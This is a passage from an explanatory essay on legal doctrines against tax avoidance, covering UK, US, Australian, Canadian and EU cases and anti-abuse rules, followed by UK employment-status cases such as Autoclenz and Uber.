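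*Hurstwood Properties v Rossendale* (2021) extended the method beyond taxes on income and gains. Owners of empty commercial buildings owe business rates, a local property tax. Some granted short leases to companies with no assets or business, so that the companies would be entitled to possession and count as the "owner" for rating purposes. The companies were then dissolved or went into liquidation without paying. The leases were genuine, but the Supreme Court held that Parliament had aimed the tax at people who could decide whether to bring a building back into use. A company that had no real ability to do this, and held a lease only to avoid rates, was not "entitled to possession" within the meaning of the statute. The ruling allowed the councils' claims to go to trial. Judges also used this method in the Rangers case (2017), on pay routed through trusts, and applied it to employment law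 in the Uber case (2021).

### What survives of Westminster

No court has overruled *Westminster*. Taxpayers still have no duty to choose the most heavily taxed way of doing something, and courts must still accept the legal rights that genuine documents create. The Barclays company did own the pipeline, for example, and Greenjacket did own the clothing companies. But judges no longer examine each document alone or assume that a tax statute always refers to the label the parties chose. Whether the Duke would win today depends on what Parliament meant by an annual payment. His case is stronger than Ramsay's because his staff could have left and kept collecting the money, which an ordinary wage would not have allowed.

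A realistic view of the facts can also favour the taxpayer. The Vaccine Research Limited Partnership claimed tax relief on about £193 million of supposed research spending. In 2014 a tribunal allowed only the £14 million that had paid for research, since most of the rest had gone round a circuit designed to return it as licence fees. HMRC then sought to tax the fees as income. In 2025 the First-tier Tribunal applied the *Ramsay* approach and found for the partnership, since HMRC could hardly tax as trading income the return of money it had treated as financing.

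### The American economic substance doctrine

American judges developed *Gregory* into the economic substance doctrine, which denies tax benefits to transactions without real economic effects or a business purpose. In *Patel v. Commissioner*, a US Tax Court decision, Judge Jones (2025) traces how the regional appeals courts came to disagree about the doctrine. Some upheld a transaction only if it had both a real economic effect and a non-tax purpose, some accepted either, and others weighed several factors.

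Congress settled this in 2010 by enacting section 7701(o) of the tax code. Where the doctrine is "relevant", a transaction must now pass both limbs of a test:

- It must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position, apart from its effect on federal income tax.
- The taxpayer must have a substantial purpose for entering into it, again apart from federal income tax.

A transaction that fails either limb lacks economic substance. For individuals, the test covers only business and income-producing activities.

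The *Patel* case shows how judges apply it. Sunil Patel, a Texas eye surgeon, set up two small insurance companies and had his medical businesses buy policies from them. The businesses deducted the premiums, and the insurers could elect to pay tax only on their investment income if each one's annual premiums stayed under $1.2 million, later $2.2 million. Patel's businesses paid these companies about $4.5 million over four years, while he kept commercial policies covering many of the same risks for $68,000 to $106,000 a year. About half of the premiums went into a pool run by another company, which returned much of the money within a year. Because the money circulated among related companies, Jones found no meaningful change in the Patels' economic position. Evidence of purpose included an email in which Patel's assistant asked for the maximum he could pay in.

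Section 6662, reproduced in GovInfo's *Title 26—Internal Revenue Code*, adds a penalty of 20% of the unpaid tax when the government disallows a tax benefit for lack of economic substance. The rate rises to 40% if the taxpayer did not adequately disclose the relevant facts on the return. On $1 million of unpaid tax, disclosure therefore reduces the penalty from $400,000 to $200,000. Disclosure on an amended return does not count if the taxpayer files it after the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has contacted them about an examination.

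Taxpayers can usually escape penalties by showing that they had reasonable cause and acted in good faith, for example by relying on professional advice. Section 6664 (text on OpenJurist) removes that defence for transactions lacking economic substance. A favourable opinion, part of what McBarnet calls "fraud insurance", therefore gives no protection against penalties on those transactions.

### Project Soy

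The most important recent test of section 7701(o) concerns Liberty Global, an American telecommunications company with a British parent. According to the federal district court in Colorado in *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States* (2023), the accounting firm Deloitte approached the company in June 2018 about a mismatch in the previous year's tax reform.

The reform was meant to make two provisions work together. Under GILTI, an American company that controlled a foreign company paid tax each year on most of the foreign company's earnings. Section 245A let the American company receive foreign earnings outside GILTI as a tax-free dividend, by deducting the full amount. But GILTI applied only if the foreign company had an American shareholder on the last day of its tax year. If the American company sold its shares in the foreign company to a related foreign company a few days earlier, new rules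 attributed the buyer's shares to the seller. The foreign company could then still count as American-controlled, and its tax year continued to 31 December, when no American shareholder remained to pay the tax. The earnings were not taxed under GILTI but could still support the deduction.

Through subsidiaries, Liberty Global owned 56.6% of Telenet Group Holding, a listed Belgian company that had risen greatly in value. Telenet Group Holding in turn owned Telenet Group, the operating business, which US tax law treated as merely a division of its owner. Judge Allison Eid's dissent in the Tenth Circuit's *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States* (2026), the appeal, describes the four steps, which took place over four days in December 2018:

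1. Telenet Group reduced the recorded value of its shares by $4.6 billion under Belgian company law. This gave its owner, Telenet Group Holding, a large monetary claim against it.
2. Telenet Group Holding bought a financing company from Telenet Group for $4. The financing company had lent money to Telenet Group, and for US tax purposes those loans now belonged directly to Telenet Group Holding.
3. Telenet Group replaced some of its ordinary shares with debt and debt-like preferred shares, then changed its Belgian legal form. It thereby became a separate corporation for US tax purposes. The law treated Telenet Group Holding as having exchanged the whole business for shares and debt in a new company, at a gain of $4.6 billion.
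4. Liberty Global's subsidiary sold its stake in Telenet Group Holding to the British parent for a $3.2 billion note, making a gain of $2.4 billion.

Debt between a company and its own division does not exist for tax purposes, so the loans came into existence for tax purposes only with the conversion in the third step. The company's advisers called this "springing to life" debt. The gain from that step counted as earnings of Telenet Group Holding, although no outsider had paid anything. American law treats the gain on selling a foreign company as a dividend, up to the amount of that company's earnings. Liberty Global could therefore treat its entire $2.4 billion gain as a dividend and cancel it with a $2.4 billion deduction under section 245A.

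The US Treasury noticed the gap and issued a temporary regulation in June 2019 that applied to the previous year. Liberty Global first filed a return that followed the regulation. Two months later it amended the return to claim the full deduction, and in 2020 it sued for a refund of about $110 million. In 2022 the district court held the regulation invalid because the Treasury had skipped the required public consultation. The government then relied on the economic substance doctrine. Holland & Hart's *Economic Substance Doctrine Nullifies Transaction* (2023) reports that the outcome also determined the result of a government suit against the company for $236 million in tax and $47 million in penalties, or about 20% of the tax.

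### The majority and the dissent

Liberty Global conceded both parts of the test by admitting that its first three steps had not meaningfully changed its economic position and had served no substantial non-tax purpose. Its case relied on the word "relevant" in section 7701(o) and on the argument that the doctrine could not apply to a company that had followed the code's mechanical rules.

On 21 April 2026 the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled 2–1 for the government. Judge Michael Murphy wrote that courts since *Gregory* had disregarded transactions that satisfied the literal terms of the code, and that Congress, when it codified the doctrine, had defined it as that same common law doctrine. He held that the doctrine is relevant when a taxpayer uses the code mechanically "to obtain a benefit not intended by Congress". The company had not tried to show that Congress intended section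 245A to work as Project Soy used it.

Liberty Global also argued that converting an entity and choosing between debt and shares were "basic business transactions", which a congressional report had said courts should respect. Murphy replied that the statute defines "transaction" to include a series of transactions, and that Project Soy as a whole was plainly not basic. Under the company's argument, any adviser could protect a complicated scheme by including one ordinary step. He accepted that Congress can grant a benefit to transactions with no economic content, as it once did for a special type of export company.

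Eid thought this made "relevant" meaningless. She read the older cases as applying the doctrine only when the provision used a term that depended on economic reality or the taxpayer's motive. The term was "reorganization" in *Gregory* and "indebtedness", "owner" or "loss" in later cases. Other provisions offer a free choice. A company may pick its classification for tax purposes, and an investor may sell shares in December solely to realise a loss. In *Cottage Savings* (1991), the Supreme Court allowed a savings association to realise losses by swapping mortgages for nearly identical ones. On her view, Liberty Global had made a real gain and merely chosen when to sell.

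Her sharpest point is that the government called the earnings from the third step artificial, yet would have taxed them under GILTI if the sale had taken place a few days later. She wrote that the government could not "seriously contend" that they were artificial on 28 December but real on 31 December. This shows that the government's label is too simple, but not that Congress meant such earnings to support a deduction without ever being subject to GILTI, which was the majority's concern.

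Her account of *Gregory* is also open to question. The statute then defined a reorganization by who controlled the new company immediately after the transfer, and Mrs Gregory met that definition. The Supreme Court added the requirement of a business reason based on the provision's purpose. If that counts as finding economic reality in the statutory text, a court could find it in "earnings and profits" or "dividend" too. Eid's test resembles the distinction Lord Hoffmann drew between legal and commercial words in *MacNiven*. Three years later, the House of Lords declined to treat that distinction as a rule.

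### Is relevance a separate question?

The district court had held that the doctrine applied whenever a transaction failed the two limbs, with no threshold question. In *Patel*, five months before the appeal ruling, the Tax Court disagreed. Jones, joined by 17 colleagues, held that Congress had plainly required a separate decision on relevance, since otherwise the word "relevant" would have no effect. To decide relevance, she looked at how courts had treated similar arrangements before 2010. They had often applied the doctrine to insurance, including in a case about a thinly funded insurance subsidiary much like Patel's, so she held that the doctrine was relevant.

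The Tenth Circuit majority neither adopted nor rejected the district court's view, calling the dispute a "red herring" because Project Soy defeated Congress's intention either way. The two courts used different methods. Murphy looked for a conflict with the purpose of the tax provision, while Jones looked for comparable cases. Project Soy might well have failed Jones's test too, since *Gregory* itself concerned a paper reorganization just before a sale. Davis Polk's *Divided 10th Circuit affirms District Court economic substance doctrine* still finds the ruling in tension with *Patel* and says it gives other taxpayers little guidance.

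Liberty Global asked the full Tenth Circuit to rehear the case in June 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *Liberty Global Wants Redo of Its $110 Million Tax Refund Appeal*, 2026). The court refused on 17 August (*Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States*). Three judges would have granted the request, including Eid, who cited *Patel* in support of her dissent. The ordinary 90-day period for petitioning the Supreme Court ended in mid-November, though a justice can extend it by up to 60 days.

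The Tax Court follows the appeals court that would hear the taxpayer's appeal, so the majority's approach governs in the Tenth Circuit's six states. *Patel* remains the Tax Court's own precedent elsewhere. In May 2026, the Tax Court approved 40% penalties against another owner of a small insurance company, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Microcaptive Case Warrants Harsher Tax Penalties, Court Says* (2026). A separate relevance test has so far not protected such taxpayers.

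### Are the judges legislating?

Business groups supporting Liberty Global accused the majority of rewriting the statute. The *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief* calls relevance a "guardrail" that Congress enacted and the judges removed. The usual complaint, that judges invented the doctrine without authority, has been weaker in America since Congress told them to apply it in 2010, though how far the doctrine extends is still open to argument.

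Another objection is that companies lack fair notice. Crowell & Moring's *Amici Rally Behind Liberty Global* summarises a trade association's argument that companies relying in good faith on express provisions can't predict when a court will recharacterise what they did, yet face penalties with no good-faith defence. This is a serious problem for a company with an unusual but commercially motivated reorganisation. The argument is less persuasive for Liberty Global, whose executives knew that the Treasury might close the gap retroactively and whose plan went through 16 versions.

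The critics' stronger argument concerns the invalid regulation. The Treasury had tried to deny the deduction by regulation but failed because it ignored the required rulemaking procedure. The government then reached much the same result through a judicial doctrine that requires no consultation. The majority's answer is that Congress had never granted the benefit, so the court was taking nothing away. That answer depends on how clearly the court can establish what Congress intended, which was easier here because Liberty Global did not contest Congress's intent.

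In Britain the objection was strongest after *Furniss*, when Lord Brightman's conditions seemed to apply to every tax, whatever its statute said. The later cases largely answer it, because Westmoreland and Barclays would have lost if judges simply struck down whatever they found artificial. *UBS* is harder to defend as pure interpretation, because the Supreme Court required a business purpose that the exemption did not mention. Parliament added its own anti-avoidance test to the same rules in 2005, after the banks had paid the bonuses, which suggests it did not think the original wording was enough. Lord Reed would reply that no sensible legislature offers an exemption to anyone who invents a pointless condition.

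Purposive construction also works only when judges can identify a provision's purpose. In *HMRC v Mayes* (2011), an offshore company paid large premiums into life insurance bonds and withdrew the money weeks later. A statutory formula treated the withdrawals as gains, on which the company owed no UK tax, and gave a matching relief to whoever cashed in the bonds. Mr Mayes bought them, cashed them in and claimed the relief. The Court of Appeal allowed his claim. The formula was not designed to measure real gains, so the judges could not say that Parliament had meant it to apply only to real ones. Two years later Parliament enacted a general anti-abuse rule, which can cancel a tax advantage even when the taxpayer's reading of the specific provision is correct.

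## Statutory anti-avoidance rules and their tests of purpose and reasonableness

Mr Mayes kept his relief in 2011 because his scheme met the formula in the legislation and the judges could find no statutory purpose that it defeated. A general anti-avoidance rule (GAAR) gives the tax authority a separate power to cancel the advantage in such a case, and often to tax the transaction the taxpayer would probably have made otherwise.

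In December 2010 the UK government asked Graham Aaronson, a tax barrister, to study whether Britain needed such a rule. A year later his group recommended a narrow one, aimed only at abusive schemes, and the government broadly accepted this (HMRC, 2020). Aaronson's report used *Mayes* as an example of a contrived scheme that judges had been unable to stop. Parliament called the result a general anti-abuse rule, and it covers arrangements made since 17 July 2013.

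### The UK's two tests

Section 207 of the *Finance Act 2013* contains a test of purpose and a test of reasonableness. Arrangements meet the purpose test if it is reasonable to conclude that gaining a tax advantage was "the main purpose, or one of the main purposes" behind them. A court decides this from all the circumstances, not just the taxpayer's stated motives.

Many people who have done nothing objectionable would meet that test. International Tax Review's *Insights on the latest UK GAAR Guidance* calls it a paradox that a rule aimed at abusive schemes has a threshold that everyday planning could meet. Someone who pays into a pension in March to reduce that year's tax has a tax purpose, and perhaps no other reason for choosing March. Lady Justice Falk dealt with a similar problem in a Court of Appeal case about a purpose test in the UK–Ireland tax treaty. According to Solicitors Journal's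 *HMRC v Burlington Loan Management*, she said that using a relief the treaty specifically grants cannot automatically trigger an anti-abuse rule.

The reasonableness test keeps most ordinary tax planning outside the rule. Arrangements are "abusive" only if, judged against the tax provisions they rely on, they "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". Lawyers call this "double reasonableness". Even a judge who thinks the arrangements unreasonable must let the taxpayer keep the tax advantage if a reasonable person could disagree.

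The judge must consider all the circumstances, including three that the Act names:

- whether the results fit the principles and policy behind the tax provisions
- whether the taxpayer used contrived or abnormal steps
- whether the taxpayer meant to exploit a shortcoming in the provisions.

The Act also gives examples of results that may indicate abuse: a taxable profit far below the economic profit, a deductible loss far above the economic loss, and a claim for repayment of tax that nobody has paid or is likely to pay. These results count only if it is reasonable to assume that the legislature did not anticipate them. Following a practice that HMRC had accepted when the taxpayer adopted it may indicate that an arrangement is not abusive.

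### Australia's dominant purpose test and PepsiCo

Australia's general rule is Part IVA of its Income Tax Assessment Act 1936, which Parliament added in 1981. The Commissioner of Taxation can cancel a tax benefit if there was a scheme, the taxpayer obtained the benefit in connection with it, and someone who took part did so for the sole or dominant purpose of obtaining that benefit for the taxpayer. A court judges purpose from eight objective matters, such as the scheme's form and substance, its timing, and how it changed the parties' finances. Part IVA has no separate test of whether the result defeats the policy of the law, but it generally doesn't apply to benefits from choices that the Act expressly offers.

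A commercial goal does not necessarily protect the taxpayer. In *Hart* (2004), a couple borrowed money to buy a new home and refinance their old one, which they rented out. They put all their repayments towards the new home, so that deductible interest built up on the part of the loan for the old one. The couple needed to borrow, but the High Court of Australia held that the dominant purpose of arranging the loan this way was to save tax.

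To find a tax benefit, a court must compare what happened with what would or might otherwise have happened. Taxpayers used to argue that a scheme had saved them nothing because they would have abandoned the whole transaction if it had been taxable. Parliament amended the rule in 2013 to require comparison with a reasonable alternative, which the court chooses by looking at the scheme's substance and ignoring tax.

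The High Court of Australia's *Commissioner of Taxation v PepsiCo Inc* (2025) tested that comparison. Schweppes Australia bottled drinks under agreements with PepsiCo and a related American company. The agreements licensed the brands without providing for a royalty. TPcases' *Australia vs PepsiCo Inc., August 2025, High Court, Case [2025] HCA 30* explains that Schweppes paid only for concentrate, which it bought from an Australian PepsiCo subsidiary. The Commissioner argued that part of the price was really a royalty to the American companies, on which they owed withholding tax. Failing that, he wanted to charge them diverted profits tax, a special tax on large multinationals that is also in Part IVA. This tax applies if obtaining the tax benefit was a "principal purpose", even if one of several, which is easier to establish than a dominant purpose.

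The Commissioner lost. All seven judges agreed that the American companies had not received or derived a royalty, so there was no withholding tax (EY, 2025). The court split 4–3 on the rest. The majority held that the price was for concentrate and nothing else. Pasialis and Wang (2025) write in *High Court confirms no royalty withholding tax and no diverted profits tax* that the diverted profits case failed for lack of a "reasonable alternative postulate". The Commissioner had compared the deal with a version that included a royalty, but the majority did not accept that independent companies could reasonably have been expected to make that deal instead. Without a tax benefit, the companies' purpose could not decide the case. The ruling is therefore relevant to the general dominant purpose rule mainly because both rules require a comparison with an alternative deal.

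### Canada's section 245 and Deans Knight

Section 245 of Canada's Income Tax Act, which dates from 1988, lets the tax authority deny a tax benefit if it results from an "avoidance transaction" that misuses a particular provision or abuses the provisions read as a whole. Before 2024, a transaction was not an avoidance transaction if the taxpayer had undertaken it primarily for genuine non-tax purposes. Now a transaction counts as one if obtaining a tax benefit was "one of the main purposes".

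The 2024 amendments also made economic substance more important. If a transaction is "significantly lacking in economic substance", that tends to show misuse or abuse, but it is not conclusive. A transaction may lack economic substance if it hardly changes the taxpayer's chance of gain and risk of loss, or if its expected tax benefit was larger than its expected non-tax return. The amendments added a penalty of 25% of the tax benefit, which taxpayers can avoid by disclosing the transaction.

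*Deans Knight Income Corp v Canada* (2023), which the Supreme Court of Canada decided under the older wording, shows how far the abuse test can go. A struggling drug research company had about C$90 million of unused losses and other deductions. Once someone acquired control of a company, usually by holding more than half of the votes, Canadian law normally stopped the company from using old losses against the profits of a new business. An investment firm called Matco paid C$3 million for a debenture convertible into 35% of the voting shares and all the non-voting shares. The company moved its old business out and agreed to do little without Matco's consent. Matco then found an investment manager, which used the empty company to raise C$100 million from the public and invest it in corporate debt. The company set its old losses against the profits.

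The court held, by seven to one, that the transactions were abusive even though nobody had acquired control in the legal sense. Parliament had restricted the use of losses to stop outsiders from buying companies for their losses, and Matco's contract had given it the "functional equivalent" of control. Justice Suzanne Côté dissented, arguing that Parliament had deliberately chosen a clear test based on votes and that the majority had replaced it with a vaguer one that nobody could apply in advance.

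### Article 6 of the EU directive

Since 2019, Article 6 of the EU's Anti-Tax Avoidance Directive has required every member state to have a general anti-avoidance rule for corporate tax. The state must ignore an arrangement if a main purpose was to obtain a tax advantage that "defeats the object or purpose" of the tax law and the arrangement is "not genuine". An arrangement is not genuine "to the extent that" it lacks valid commercial reasons reflecting economic reality, so a tax authority can ignore one artificial step and keep the rest of the transaction. States may adopt stricter rules, and the directive leaves penalties to them.

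### One scheme under all four rules

Suppose a company called Alder owns a warehouse that cost £30 million and is now worth £20 million. A seller cannot deduct a loss on a sale if it holds more than half of the votes in the buyer, because the legislature wanted sellers to deduct losses only on property they had really given up. Alder sells the warehouse to a new company in which it and its bank each hold half of the votes. The bank gets a fixed return, while a contract gives Alder 95% of any later gain or loss in the warehouse's value. Alder stays in the building and claims a £10 million loss, which saves it £2.5 million at a tax rate of 25%.

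All four rules would probably defeat this version, because Alder has no reason for the sale apart from tax and has kept nearly all the risk. The penalties could reach £1.5 million in the UK, and would normally be £1.25 million in Australia (half that if Alder had a reasonably arguable case) and £625,000 in Canada unless Alder had disclosed the sale.

In another version of the example, the bank is replaced by a logistics firm that is putting £20 million into expanding the warehouse. The firm insists on half of the votes and uses them, but it doesn't want the property risk, so Alder keeps its 95%. Alder also wants the tax saving, but the expansion is its stronger reason for selling the warehouse to the joint company.

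| Rule | Purpose required | Likely result with the logistics firm |
|---|---|---|
| UK | One main purpose | Alder keeps the deduction. It meets the purpose test, but a reasonable person could defend the deal. |
| Australia | Dominant purpose | Alder keeps the deduction, because the expansion was its dominant purpose. |
| Canada | One main purpose | Alder may well lose the deduction, because it kept the risk that the legislature expected a seller to give up. |
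| EU | One main purpose | Alder keeps the deduction if the sale and the 95% contract both have valid commercial reasons. |

The Canadian result is the least certain. A court following *Deans Knight* would look for the reason behind the voting threshold, and having a real business partner would not overcome the objection that Alder still bears nearly all of the loss. In Australia, the Commissioner could also attack the 95% contract as a separate scheme, as he attacked the form of the loan in *Hart*.

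### The UK Advisory Panel and the gold scheme

HMRC cannot normally use the UK rule until it has referred the scheme, or an equivalent one, to the GAAR Advisory Panel. According to the panel's page, *General Anti-Abuse Rule (GAAR) Advisory Panel*, HMRC's commissioners appoint the panel's members, and the panel also approves HMRC's guidance on the rule. Three members consider each case and state whether the taxpayer's course of action was reasonable. Their opinion is not binding, but a court must take it into account.

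The Panel gave its first opinion in July 2017, on a company that wanted to reward its two owner-directors with about £150,000 each. The company bought gold for them from a dealer. The directors sold it at once and used the proceeds to pay the company's bill to the dealer. The company then owed the directors that money, which they could draw out in cash. They also promised to pay the same sum, adjusted for inflation, to an employee trust some years later.

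Special rules tax rewards that employees receive through trusts and other third parties. One subsection reduced the charge if the employee had given something in return for an asset. Unlike a neighbouring subsection, it did not exclude cases of tax avoidance. The directors claimed that their promise to the trust reduced the charge to zero.

The GAAR Advisory Panel found in *GAAR Panel opinion employee reward using gold bullion* (2017) that all three circumstances named in the Act counted against the scheme. Cash would have been simpler and cheaper than gold, and it was abnormal for employees to take on their employer's obligation to fund a trust. The members thought the most likely commercial alternative was for the company to pay the trust and the trust to lend the money to the directors, who would then have owed tax on it. They considered it "inconceivable" that Parliament had anticipated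 a charge of zero. They gave little weight to the Act's examples of abusive results, which compare taxable and economic amounts, because Parliament had deliberately based this charge on something other than the economic benefit. They did not need to decide whether the directors actually intended to pay the trust.

Later referrals were very similar to each other. Tax Adviser's *A review of cases that have gone to the GAAR panel* (2022) counted 19 published opinions, at least 80% of them about contrived employment schemes. HMRC can apply one opinion to everyone who used an equivalent scheme, and by 2021 it had issued more than 3,700 notices in this way.

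The GAAR Advisory Panel published twenty opinions in HMRC's favour before its first for a taxpayer (Stein, *First GAAR Advisory Panel Decision in Taxpayer's Favour*, 2022). In that case, a parent company had lent money to its main shareholder (BKL, *Participator loans*, 2022). A company owes tax on such a loan if the shareholder does not repay it in time, and this shareholder repaid it by borrowing from elsewhere in the group. The Panel found no contrived steps, and the new loan could give rise to the same tax later. The Panel also called the legislation's failure to cover group loans "a big and obvious matter" and, BKL reports, did not think the GAAR could correct it. That reasoning protects taxpayers who use a wide and obvious gap in the legislation, but not those who use a narrow one.

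The Panel has since found against taxpayers again. HMRC's *GAAR Advisory Panel opinion of 29 October 2024* (2024) concerns employees who sold one another pension obligations, and its *GAAR Advisory Panel opinion of 29 July 2026* (2026) concerns a disguised pay scheme and the people who enabled it. The published record may be incomplete because HMRC publishes an opinion only if it can keep the taxpayer anonymous, according to its *Tax avoidance* (2017).

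### Has a British court applied the rule?

No UK court or tribunal appears to have decided a case under the GAAR. The closest is the First-tier Tribunal's *Wired Orthodontics Limited & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2023), about the company in the gold scheme. HMRC argued that the scheme failed under ordinary tax law and relied on the GAAR only as a fallback. The tribunal held that the gold was a reward for the directors' work, so it was taxable as earnings. It also refused the company a deduction for the £300,000 of gold and the £40,500 fee, since one purpose of the spending was to obtain that deduction. It therefore did not consider the GAAR. In August 2024 the Upper Tribunal found that the taxpayers had no arguable grounds for appeal, according to Taxation's *Taxpayers had no arguable grounds for appeal* (2024).

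Judges who read tax statutes purposively can defeat many schemes without a statutory anti-avoidance rule. HMRC may refer a scheme to the GAAR Advisory Panel without accepting that it works, so a scheme can receive a GAAR opinion and then fail on other grounds, as this one did.

Tax Journal's *GAAR opinions appeals* suggests another reason for the lack of rulings. Taxpayers who contest the GAAR and lose face a penalty of 60% of the tax, so they may prefer to settle. But the penalty covers only arrangements made since 15 September 2016, so it cannot have discouraged taxpayers with earlier arrangements, including the directors who bought the gold in 2014.

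### The rule-of-law objection

Critics argue that people should be able to find out what tax they owe before they act. McBarnet records that British solicitors' and accountants' bodies called *Ramsay* uncertain, effectively retrospective and open to arbitrary use by officials, much the same objections that critics made to FRS 5. These objections apply equally to a statutory general anti-avoidance rule (GAAR), under which a taxpayer may follow every specific provision and learn years later that an official considers the result abusive.

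Supporters reply that taxpayers have had notice since the rule was enacted. A court applying the UK rule in 2026 to a scheme from 2020 is not changing the law of 2020. HMRC also publishes guidance with worked examples, and it had already condemned bonuses paid in platinum sponge in one of them before the Panel considered gold. This is a good answer for anyone who buys a close copy of a known scheme, but a weaker one for a company in Matco's position, which had a clear statutory rule about control and had to guess how far beyond it a court would look. Canada's amendments did have some retroactive effect. They became law in June 2024 but lowered the purpose threshold for transactions from the beginning of that year, although the government had published its proposals in 2023 and the new penalty did not apply retroactively.

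The UK rule limits official discretion by requiring HMRC to consult the Panel and prove that the arrangements were abusive. Tax Research UK's *The new General Anti-Abuse Rule panel is all from the tax profession* (2013) predicted that Panel members from private practice and big business would tolerate more avoidance than the public would. The Panel's many opinions for HMRC count against that prediction but don't disprove it, because HMRC chooses which schemes to refer and has mostly chosen blatant ones. For the same reason, these opinions don't show that the Panel would restrain HMRC in a difficult case. The 2022 loan opinion is better evidence that it might.

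Supporters also say that only deliberate avoiders risk being caught by the rules. The double reasonableness test makes this largely true in Britain, where Alder's deal with the logistics firm would probably be safe. It has been less true in Canada since 2024. A company there can have sound business reasons for a deal, admit that tax was also important, and still have to defend its reading of a provision's purpose.

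### Why agencies hesitate to use the rule

The same uncertainty worries officials. Like the Financial Reporting Review Panel, a tax authority that goes to court risks a ruling that weakens its powers. McBarnet found that after *Ramsay*, the Inland Revenue told tax inspectors not to rely on the decision without clearance from head office, because it did not want a weak case to determine how far the new approach reached. It also met professional bodies to negotiate when it would use the approach. Australian judges in the 1970s interpreted Part IVA's predecessor so narrowly that Parliament replaced it.

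Her interviews predate the UK rule, but HMRC's choice of cases is consistent with them. After the gold opinion, Pinsent Masons' *HMRC will focus on mass market schemes after successful first GAAR panel* predicted that HMRC would build a record of wins against marketed schemes and avoid the risk of defeat over large corporate transactions. The published opinions up to 2022 largely fit that prediction. They don't establish that HMRC chose its cases to avoid defeat, since promoters were still selling pay schemes in large numbers and HMRC could use a single opinion against thousands of buyers. Some agencies do pursue difficult opponents, as the Australian Commissioner did in taking the PepsiCo dispute to the country's highest court, where he lost on diverted profits tax by one vote.

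## Contract labels and working reality in employment law

General anti-avoidance rules deal with tax. Firms also draft contracts to escape duties to the people who work for them, and British tribunals have had no comparable rule to help them decide when to accept those contracts.

UK employment law divides people who work for others into three groups. Employees have a contract of employment and the widest rights, including protection from unfair dismissal. An intermediate group, usually called workers, are self-employed but personally provide services as part of someone else's business. They have rights to the minimum wage, paid holiday and protection if they report wrongdoing. People who run their own business, with a firm as their client, have none of these rights.

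Suppose a self-employed courier works 40 hours a week at £11 an hour and takes 5.6 weeks off a year, the legal minimum for paid holiday. She earns about £20,400 a year. If she were a worker, the firm would owe her the minimum wage (£12.71 an hour since April 2026) and holiday pay, a total of about £26,400. If she were an employee, the firm would normally also owe about £3,200 in employer's national insurance, a payroll tax.

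### Substitution and "no obligation" clauses

Under a test judges have used since 1968, employees agree to do the work themselves in return for pay and to accept a sufficient degree of control. Each side must also owe the other some minimum obligation. The definition of a worker is wider, but it still requires a person to agree to do the work personally.

Under a "no obligation" clause, the firm need not offer work and the person need not accept it. The clause undermines a claim to be an employee, but it is less useful against a claim to be a worker, because someone can be a worker during each shift without having to accept another.

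A substitution clause lets the person send someone else to do the job. It can defeat a claim to either employee or worker status, since both depend on personal service. A genuine right to send a substitute counts even if nobody ever uses it, so a firm that expects nobody to use it gives up almost nothing by including the clause. The right must be broad, however. In *Pimlico Plumbers* (2018), a plumber who could send only another of the company's plumbers was still a worker.

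### The car valeters

The UK Supreme Court's *Autoclenz Limited v Belcher and others* (2011) concerned 20 valeters who cleaned cars for Autoclenz at an auction site in Derbyshire. Their contracts described them as self-employed subcontractors, and in 2004 the Inland Revenue had leaned towards the same view. In 2007 Autoclenz issued new documents with a substitution clause and a "no obligation" clause. Anyone who refused to sign would have got no more work. The tribunal judge strongly suspected that one valeter, Paul Huntington, had signed without reading the contract. That November the valeters claimed the minimum wage and paid holiday.

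In practice, the valeters worked in teams to a detailed specification, using equipment and materials that Autoclenz supplied. Autoclenz set their rates of pay, changed them when it chose, and prepared the invoices they supposedly sent it. The site manager testified that valeters had to tell him in advance if they could not come, and that he could not have done his job without relying on them to turn up.

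The ordinary test for a sham requires both sides to intend the documents to give a false picture, so it would not have helped the valeters. Autoclenz had imposed the terms, and the valeters knew that it regarded them as self-employed. Lord Clarke held that this test was too narrow for employment contracts. Organisations that offer work can often dictate the written terms, so a signature may be poor evidence of what the two sides agreed. A tribunal must consider the parties' relative bargaining power and treat the document as only part of the evidence.

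Lord Clarke approved an earlier judge's warning that "armies of lawyers" might, as a matter of form, insert clauses allowing a person to send a substitute or refuse work. If nobody seriously expects the person to do either, the clause does not change the relationship. The tribunal had found that the valeters agreed to turn up each day and do the work themselves, and the Supreme Court upheld the tribunal's decision that they were employees.

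McClelland (2012), in *A Purposive Approach to Employment Protection or a Missed Opportunity?*, concludes that considering bargaining power under this approach does not include judging whether the terms are fair. A firm could therefore impose a harsh term, follow it in practice, and argue that it was part of the true agreement.

### Uber's drivers

In *Uber BV and others v Aslam and others* (2021), Uber relied on documents that described each driver as an independent business contracting directly with passengers. Under these documents, Uber's Dutch company supplied the technology, and Uber London, its local subsidiary, acted only as the drivers' booking agent. Uber argued in the UK Supreme Court that nothing in practice contradicted the documents, so *Autoclenz* gave the court no reason to disregard them. One Court of Appeal judge had agreed.

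Lord Leggatt found that Uber London had no written agreement with the drivers, and that no evidence showed they had ever authorised it to act as their agent. That would have been enough to decide the appeal against Uber, but he also considered how much a written contract should count in general.

In *Uber BV v Aslam*, Lord Leggatt reasoned that the drivers were claiming rights that Parliament had created, so the court had to interpret the statute before any contract. He used the purposive method that judges had developed in tax cases after *Ramsay*. Parliament wanted to protect people who depend on, and are subordinate to, someone who controls their work and pay. That person can usually write the contract too, so if courts started from the contract, an employer could decide for itself whether the law applied.

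The employment statutes also void any term that purports to exclude or limit their operation. Leggatt held that this covers indirect attempts to do so, such as a clause in which drivers "acknowledge" that Uber does not direct or control them. He thought the same rule could explain why the valeters' substitution clause had no effect.

The drivers had considerable freedom. They owned their cars, chose their hours and could work for Uber's competitors. But Leggatt pointed to five facts that showed how closely Uber controlled them once they logged on:

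- Uber set the fares and its own fee, which was 20% for the two drivers in the test case.
- Uber dictated the terms on which they worked.
- Uber hid the passenger's destination until pick-up, warned drivers who accepted fewer than 80% of requests, and could log them off for ten minutes if they kept refusing.
- Uber vetted their cars, suggested their routes, and removed experienced drivers whose average rating stayed below 4.4 out of 5.
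- Uber stopped drivers and passengers from exchanging contact details, so drivers could not build up customers of their own.

In practice drivers could earn more only by working longer. Leggatt contrasted them with hotels on a booking website, which set their own prices and compete on quality. The drivers were therefore workers whenever they had the app on, were in their licensed area and were willing to accept trips.

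### Deliveroo's riders

Both sides in *Uber* accepted that the drivers had to do the driving themselves. Deliveroo, a food delivery company, won its case on that point.

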